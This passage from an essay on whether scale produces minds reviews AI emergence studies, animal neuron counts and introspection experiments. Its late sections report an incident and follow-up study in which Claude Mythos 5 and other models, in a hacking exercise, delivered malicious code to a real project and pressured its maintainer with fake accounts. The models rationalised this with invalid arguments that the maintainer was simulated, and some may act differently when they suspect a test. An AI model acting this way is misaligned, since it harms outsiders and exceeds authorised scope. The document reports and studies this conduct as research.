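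For most of early training, a model gave the right number almost no probability. The probability then rose abruptly as some attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant numbers. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump, and this alone recovered most of the improvement. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

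In another sudden change, called grokking, a network learns its training examples but only much later begins to handle new ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the general method develops inside the network while it still relies on memorised answers, so behaviour can change more suddenly than the mechanism behind it. Grokking also depends on chance. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), one network learning to add 3-digit numbers suddenly began to solve new sums, while another with a different random start never did better than guessing.

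These changes during training can't be size thresholds, because the number of parameters stays the same throughout. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and colleagues that found thresholds in loss, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On some tests, all three models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain value, then improved abruptly, even under continuous scoring. That value was similar for all three. A smaller model could therefore reach the threshold by training for longer, if it had enough capacity to get its loss that low.

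Loss does not fully explain a model's abilities either. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss have equal abilities only if they learned from the same data. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was also a real threshold in model size, though its position depended on the data. Both thresholds showed up in the loss itself.

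### Whether size is necessary, helpful or enough

Many abilities require a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve without a minimum number of layers, because each layer can carry out only part of the search. Zhao and colleagues found that single-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. The general method first appeared at three layers, but most networks learned it only at larger sizes, so the size at which a typical model succeeds can be well above the minimum.

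The minimum size also depends on what else the system can use. A network that writes down intermediate results can use them in its next calculation, so it needs fewer layers to solve a long problem. This would explain why written-out steps began to help LaMDA with 8-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. A network that can search a library doesn't have to store every fact in its parameters. If sapience has a minimum size, that minimum may therefore be much lower for a system with notes and tools than for one that must do everything internally.

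Size also helps beyond the minimum. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give a network more chances to find one. If each head had a 5 per cent chance, 8 heads would find the pattern 34 per cent of the time, 32 heads 81 per cent and 128 heads 99.9 per cent. Size would then seem to have produced the larger network's ability. But just as no amount of lead can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, no number of heads would be enough if the design or the data gave each head no chance of finding the pattern.

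If the critical-mass theory is right, size alone is enough to produce a mind. We can test this by comparing networks of equal size that differ in some other way. The simplest comparison is between a network before and after training. The number of parameters is the same, but the untrained network produces nonsense. Limiting the theory to trained networks would concede that something besides size is essential. The pairs in the next table are more informative because both networks in each pair were trained.

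| Networks of equal size | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters (Zhao and colleagues) | Random start | Some scored near 0 on a multiple-choice exam, others 25 per cent or more |
| The same models | Share of exam questions in the training text | At 5 per cent, most scored near 0; above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around 25 per cent or better |
| Six-layer grammar models (Zhao and colleagues) | Random start | Most scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 |
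| Four-layer networks predicting a pattern of 512 cells (Baherwani and colleagues) | A built-in preference for the relevant cells | Without it, no progress in 10,000 steps; with it, almost immediate learning |

The exam questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The models that scored near 0 had failed to learn how to give an answer in the right form, and the others had mainly learned the form. Zhao and colleagues had also reset the last layer of each model, to avoid training many models from scratch. The difference between the two groups of models therefore reflects a basic skill, and is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

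The grammar models are a better example. They had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples were consistent with two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn that does run can move", the first rule gives "Can my unicorn that does run move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn that run can move?" Models with the same size and training data learned different rules and applied them consistently. Extra size made it possible to learn a systematic rule but did not determine which one.

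The last pair separates capacity from learning. A network learned the task quickly once Baherwani and colleagues directed its attention to the right cells, while a network of the same size seemed incapable of the task without that help. A researcher who saw only the second result might have concluded that the network was too small. Baherwani and colleagues also found that a different design, the MLP-Mixer, learned one of their artificial tasks about ten times as efficiently as the usual design but did worse on another. All these networks were small, with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues say the results may not carry over to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

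Comparisons between larger models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. The PaLM model had also used less training compute. They suggest that better data and PaLM's way of splitting up numbers may have helped, though nobody had tested each difference separately. Training on human feedback had an even larger effect in OpenAI's InstructGPT, where people rated the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters above those of much larger models.

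Size alone is therefore not enough, contrary to the critical-mass theory. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that within a family of models with a suitable design and data, enough size makes many abilities almost certain. The judgement of words in context fits this claim, as do the number sequences that every model above a certain size learned. The weaker claim may matter more than the original theory to a developer who already has a good design and plenty of data. It could also apply to sapience, if reasoning, self-knowledge and judgement depend on size in the same way as these simpler abilities.

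Turing's comparison also requires each event to set off others, as in an atomic pile. Smooth scaling laws may instead result from thousands of separate skills that a model learns suddenly, each at a different time. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support this explanation. If so, a growing model would cross many small thresholds, and there need not be a single size at which it gained a mind.

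Some abilities help to produce others. One is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues of 22 tasks, in which the supposed emergent abilities disappeared on all but two when the prompts contained no examples. In-context learning had apparently made many other abilities possible. Berti and colleagues doubt that this result still holds for newer models, which reason far better. Even in the older models, the study found one skill with many uses rather than a chain reaction, in which each new skill would produce more.

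Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want a different kind of evidence. In physics, a new property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole system can predict its behaviour without tracking every part. Temperature and pressure, for example, predict much of what a gas will do without a record of its molecules. By this standard, a sudden rise in a test score is weak evidence of emergence unless researchers also find a new mechanism inside the network that explains it. The attention patterns behind the number sequences are a small example of such a mechanism. Berti and colleagues report that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' full list have never been tested this way, and nobody has identified a mechanism that appears in every sufficiently large system and makes it sapient.

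## Brain size and neuron counts across species

Animal brains offer another test of whether size is enough to produce a mind. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, an African elephant's about 4.6 and a human's about 1.5, but there is little sign that whales or elephants are more sapient than humans. Researchers have therefore looked for a better measure of size than mass.

One candidate measure is the encephalisation quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score highest, at 7 to 8. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that the elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a camel or squirrel. Capuchin monkeys also score above the great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues prefer to count neurons, the cells that process information.

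### Two ways to count neurons

Nobody can count every neuron in a large brain, so researchers count a sample and multiply. One method, the isotropic fractionator, begins by turning the brain into a liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

1. They cut the brain into blocks and grind each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid.
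2. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, dye the DNA and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples.
3. They add an antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons, which tells them what share of the cells were neurons.

If 100 nanolitres of liquid contain 100 nuclei, each millilitre contains a million. A block that produced 50 millilitres therefore had 50 million cells, and if the antibody marks a fifth of the nuclei, 10 million of those cells were neurons.

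The other method, stereology, leaves the tissue intact. Researchers count the neurons inside small frames placed at random on thin slices, calculate their density, and multiply it by the volume of the whole region.

Even the human figures are uncertain. The usual total of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with such a small sample the average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion, while a later study of five women's brains gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure but recommends using such estimates cautiously. For the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that supports reasoning, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies.

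### Elephants and primates

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. However, 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. The elephant had 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. The extra neurons may help control the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle fibres, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*.

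Herculano-Houzel had proposed that mental ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. By that measure, this result would put elephants far ahead of humans, so she and her colleagues now emphasise the cortex alone. The table gives fractionator counts for several species, mostly from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues.

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex |
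|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 billion |

A rhesus monkey has as many cortical neurons as a giraffe, whose brain is more than seven times as heavy. In most mammals, neurons become larger and more widely spaced as the cortex grows, but in primates their density falls much less. According to the formulas that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted, a tenfold increase in cortical neurons requires about 12 times the cortical mass in a primate but about 38 times in other mammals. As primates, humans have densely packed neurons as well as a large brain.

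### The dispute over whales and dolphins

The pilot whale, a large dolphin, may break this pattern. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate that ten pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This was almost twice the human number found with the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why humans are more intelligent than whales. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) report that killer whales also have more cortical neurons than humans.

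Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted only about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale, based on the pattern in related land animals. To test such predictions, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the fractionator on a minke whale and found 3.2 billion. An earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species. Avelino-de-Souza's team attributes the difference to sampling, since the earlier researchers had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, on 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000.

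Small samples alone can't explain a gap this large. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 neurons in each pilot whale, which gives a random error of roughly 7 per cent. Random errors would also make some estimates too low, yet the estimates for all ten animals were between 29 and 46 billion. If the true number is about 3 billion, the method must have had a systematic error, such as counting frames that fell too often on dense tissue.

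Ridgway and colleagues' densities have a systematic error. For the killer whale, they averaged the six cortical layers without weighting them by thickness, and got 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre. But the top layer is thick and has only 494, while the next has 37,165. If the top layer made up a third of the cortex, the second a twentieth and the other four equal shares of the rest, the true average would be about 11,300. That would reduce the total neuron count by almost a third, but leave it far above the 4.7 billion that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict.

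The fractionator has its own weakness. Goriely notes that the antibody doesn't mark every type of neuron. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues are reassured that both methods gave similar numbers of other cells in the minke whale. But missing almost 10 billion neurons would have raised the count of other cells by only about 8 per cent, too little to notice. Still, the two methods have agreed in side-by-side tests on other brains, and the low count fits the pattern in land mammals. The low count is probably closer to the truth for the minke whale, though it comes from a single animal. The low figure for pilot whales is still a prediction.

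Researchers may also be underestimating what whales can do. Mortensen and colleagues cite evidence of self-recognition, cooperation and tool use in whales and dolphins, while Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that there is no solid behavioural evidence that they match great apes. An animal without hands could reason well and never build anything. Laboratory tests may also miss social skills. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, observe that experiments favour quick rewards, whereas the benefits of managing relationships in a stable group can take a lifetime to measure. Pilot whales live in large groups led by females, so food-based tests might miss much of their ability.

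### Self-control in 36 species

Comparing a few famous species can't show how closely ability follows brain size. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, of which 23 were primates, six were other mammals and seven were birds. They used two tasks:

- **The cylinder task.** An animal learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube. An animal that reaches straight for the visible food hits the wall and fails the trial.
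- **The A-not-B task.** An animal repeatedly finds food under one container. It then watches the experimenter move the food to another, and fails if it searches in the old place.

Great apes did best at holding back an impulse. Across all species, absolute brain volume predicted scores better than anything else the researchers measured, including social group size. Brain volume relative to body size predicted scores among primates, but had no significant effect across the whole sample. This supports the idea that bigger brains improve at least this part of judgement.

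It is less clear whether the tasks measure self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that the results don't reveal how self-control evolved. Neither task made an animal choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Each animal also took the A-not-B test only once, so its result was either a pass or a fail. Dunbar and Shultz analysed five similar tasks that other researchers had given to primates and found that they fell into two groups. One included the A-not-B task and waiting for a larger reward, and the other included reaching around a transparent barrier. The cylinder task resembles the barrier task, so MacLean's two tasks may measure different abilities.

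### Crows and parrots

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports how 25 birds from the crow family did on the cylinder task. The table compares their scores with some of MacLean's.

| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
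| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus monkey | 80% | 89 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 |

Jackdaws outscored gorillas even though a jackdaw's brain is about one ninety-fourth the size of a gorilla's. Brain volume still mattered among birds. If Kabadayi and colleagues used natural logarithms, their results imply that doubling a bird's brain volume multiplied its odds of success on a trial by about 1.6. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) concludes that brain size predicts performance within a group of related animals but not between groups.

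The comparison has weaknesses. Ravens and chimpanzees both got every trial right, so a harder task might separate them. The crows had also encountered transparent objects since they were young, while four of MacLean's bird species improved during the test, perhaps because they were still learning about transparency. But crows also do well on other tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match on a wider range of problems, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that crows and parrots rank with great apes in how long they will wait for a better reward.

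Neuron counts help explain how such small brains do so well. Chappell describes a 2016 study by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculates that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the counterpart of the mammalian cortex, for every one in the cerebellum. The figure for mammals is 0.26. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that bird species with more neurons in the pallium invent new behaviours more often.

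### Brain volume and test scores among people

Comparisons among people avoid many of the problems of testing different species. People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the link is modest. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports that an early analysis of 24 brain-scanning studies found a correlation of 0.33, while a later one of 88 studies found 0.24. The earlier estimate may have been higher because researchers are more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that a reanalysis of healthy adults gave 0.31, and that studies with better intelligence tests found correlations of up to 0.39. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, confirmed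 a positive link in data from over 26,000 people.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and one of 0.39 means about 15 per cent. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than the mean would average between 104 and 106. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58 to 63 per cent of the time.

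It is also uncertain whether extra neurons cause this difference. Among the five women's brains Goriely discusses, the lightest weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a trend, but they show that volume can be a poor guide to a person's neuron count. Childhood health or genes could also affect both brain volume and test scores without one causing the other.

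### Language and culture

Human achievements depend on more than individual brains. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. A hunter-gatherer 50,000 years ago probably had about as many cortical neurons as a modern physicist. The difference in what they can do comes mainly from culture, since the physicist can use ideas that thousands of earlier people worked out and recorded.

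Language could turn a small biological advantage into a large difference in ability. Suppose one species loses most of each generation's discoveries, while another passes on slightly more than it loses. After a thousand generations, the second species could have science even if its members were only a little better at learning. Comparing the achievements of humans and chimpanzees would then greatly exaggerate the difference between their brains.

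A brain must be able to learn a culture before it can benefit from it, and that ability may require many neurons, a particular organisation, or both. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, for example, have not acquired a full human language. Culture therefore better explains why modern humans know more than their ancestors than why humans can learn language and chimpanzees can't.

### Size as a necessary or sufficient condition

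The elephant is good evidence that neither brain mass nor the total number of neurons is sufficient for human-level sapience. The evidence that the number of cortical neurons is also insufficient is weaker. The lowest human count in the three studies of the cortex was 7.2 billion, slightly below the 8 to 9 billion that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give for gorillas and orangutans. Counts from different laboratories may not be comparable, but if these are, a person can have fewer cortical neurons than a gorilla, and something else must explain the difference in sapience. Pilot whales would be a stronger counterexample if they do have 37 billion cortical neurons, unless they are more sapient than anyone has shown.

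Crows show self-control and solve problems flexibly with brains of 5 to 15 cubic centimetres, so neither ability requires a large brain. Both may still require many neurons, because crows have far more than their brain size suggests. No one can work out the minimum neuron count for human-level sapience from these comparisons, because humans are the only clear example and also differ from other animals in language, culture and brain organisation. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* points out that complex thinking doesn't require the architecture of a mammal's brain, as birds show. This supports the claim that more than one kind of system could be sapient.

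## Whether self-knowledge and judgement grow with model size

Researchers can ask a language model how sure it is of its answer, which they can't do with a crow. This lets them use models to study self-knowledge and judgement, the parts of sapience that exams mostly leave out. But a model trained on human writing can talk like someone with self-knowledge whether or not it has any, so a useful test compares what the model reports about itself with something researchers can measure independently.

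### Confidence and accuracy

One such test measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches, on average, the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated if 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 and 55 are right, it is overconfident by 20 and 5 percentage points, an average error of 12.5 points.

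Larger models tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models get better at evaluating their own answers as they grow, although calibration is worse on complex or unfamiliar tasks. But calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median confidence models stated was between 80 and 100 per cent at every size. Larger models were better calibrated because they were right more often, while their stated confidence hardly changed. A model that always claims 90 per cent confidence cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but its calibration error still falls from 50 points to 10 if its accuracy rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

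Hard questions expose this habit. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, *BAS* (2026) reports typical errors of 60 to 90 points. Researchers can reduce these to a few points from outside the model, by checking how often it was right at each level of confidence and adjusting its later statements to match. If it was right 30 per cent of the time when it claimed 95 per cent confidence, they treat later claims of 95 per cent as 30 per cent.

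*BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that post-training can make models systematically overconfident, and *SupportCal* (2026) notes that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions. The two versions have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Text prediction directly rewards accurate probabilities. If a word is correct 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that gives it 0.9 averages 1.10 bits. Post-training may instead reward answers that sound confident.

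### Planting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Jack Lindsey changed a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. He first recorded the model's activations, the numbers its units produce, as it processed a request such as "Tell me about dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations on some trials. The prompt was the same on every trial, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the text.

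To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, name the concept correctly and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not become more likely to say yes.

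In one failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected the model's words even though the model had not reported it.

Another experiment tested whether a model could recognise its own intentions. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the pattern for bread into its activations before the inserted reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it gave a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activity, which is a form of self-knowledge, but it made up the reason.

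Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, also did best, which suggests that introspection improves with general ability. Among the other Claude models, however, success did not closely follow capability. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Replications and objections

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false positive in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Qwen detected 4 to 54 per cent of the concepts and Llama 4 to 32 per cent, depending on the layer injected. Llama had the lower peak despite being larger, with 405 billion parameters to Qwen's 235 billion, but the two models also differ in design and training.

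Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75 per cent were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

Injections can also make a model agree with absurd claims. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a tendency to say yes can't explain all of its successes at that setting. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's sensitivity to injections ranged from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent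 across 24 differently worded prompts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had passed Lindsey's version often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they could choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer, they did not reliably distinguish these trials from ones with an injection.

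Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. It would often be right, but it would not be introspecting, because, like a smoke alarm, it would react to a signal without representing its own states.

A later experiment makes it less likely that models merely detect that something is unusual. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to identify the position. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters were right between 44 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Random patterns of equal strength did not produce this result. Zou and colleagues found one small group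 of attention heads that affected whether the model reported an injection and another that affected which position it chose. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different position, the model tended to choose that position.

This shows that the report depends on the internal change and contains information about where that change is. It doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because ten smoke alarms in ten rooms could also locate a fire. Zou and colleagues also selected the concepts that models located most accurately, so accuracy would probably be lower for an average concept.

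None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything. In some trials, Opus 4.1 described an emotional reaction to the injected concept, but Lindsey could not check this and did not try to settle whether the model has experiences. A model could accurately monitor its own activity, and so have an element of sapience, without being sentient. Qwen's claims about its hands also show that a model's description of a feeling is weak evidence that it has one.

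### Size or later training

Within a family of models, size seems to help. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked models which of several sentences contained an injected concept, so a bias towards answering yes couldn't help. At the best settings, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the 3 and 8 billion versions were right about 65 and 88 per cent of the time. Hahami and colleagues then trained the models on examples of the task. The table gives their accuracy with ten sentences, averaged over many layers and strengths, where guessing would score 10 per cent.

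| Llama model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Training reversed the order, and the smallest model did best. Hahami and colleagues report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The smallest model's average on that task rose from 30 to 52 per cent, but random guessing would score 50, so the evidence for a general skill is weak.

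Ordinary post-training can also produce the ability without practice at the task. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters. After training on example answers, the model reported an injection about 12 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. After preference training, which rewards the model for favouring the better of two answers, it reported an injection about 10 points more often when there was one than when there was none. When Macar and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers, the model again did worse than chance.

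Post-training can hide the ability as well. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, detected 11 per cent of injections at a moderate strength. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, detection rose to 64 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that developers had trained the model to deny having thoughts. An introspection score therefore depends partly on how readily a model reports what it detects, and a larger model could score lower because its developer trained it to say less about its internal states.

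### Other minds and moral advice

Judging what to do usually requires understanding other people. A standard test describes someone who leaves a room before another person moves an object, then asks where the first person will look for it. To answer correctly, a model must keep the person's belief separate from the facts. For *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 problems of this kind, each with eight variations, and a model had to answer all eight correctly to solve a problem. Small and old models solved none of the problems, two versions of GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children.

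The trend fits the idea that social reasoning grows with size, but GPT-4 also had newer training. Models that succeed on such stories may also fail when the details change slightly. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When he made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that a person looking at it would believe the label. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the example shows that a model can pass the standard version by recognising a familiar kind of story.

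Models can also give moral advice that people respect. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, not whether the model would follow it.

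### Whether stated judgement governs conduct

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

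Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in a simulation to find out whether this belief explained the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

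With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than the information about the harm did. A model with good judgement would have shown the same restraint based on that information, without the prohibition.

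Five of the six other models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the gap. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used the assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the task.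 Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did.

They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
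| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so this is weak evidence of good judgement. A more capable model with the same priorities might overcome those obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this partly explains why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to Sol and Astra.

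The newer Claude models attacked much less often, so more capable models don't always behave worse. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and they might act differently when they don't suspect a test. Astra's figure is also uncertain because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could be harmed.

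These comparisons can't show what size contributes, because the developers don't publish the models' sizes and the models were also trained differently. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to confirm this. If they are right, the gap comes from post-training rather than size.

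### The imitation objection

All of this behaviour might be imitation. Human writing is full of confessions, doubts and moral verdicts, and Lindsey acknowledges that it gives models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents". A model that predicts text better will also reproduce such language better, so larger models would sound wiser and more self-aware even if they had no judgement or self-knowledge. The behaviour of Mythos 5 fits this explanation well, because it responded as a conscientious person would when asked about ethics and as a determined hacker would when given a hacking exercise.

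The injection experiments are the best reply. A model that only imitated text would report injections equally often with or without one, because the prompt is identical. The better models report them far more often when they are real. Lindsey told Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that this ability "emerged without training", meaning Anthropic had not trained the models for the task. Imitation is still a good explanation for the details models add, such as Qwen's apples and the invented reasons for saying "bread". Singh and colleagues point out that people also make up explanations for their own behaviour, so such inventions don't by themselves show that a mind lacks self-knowledge.

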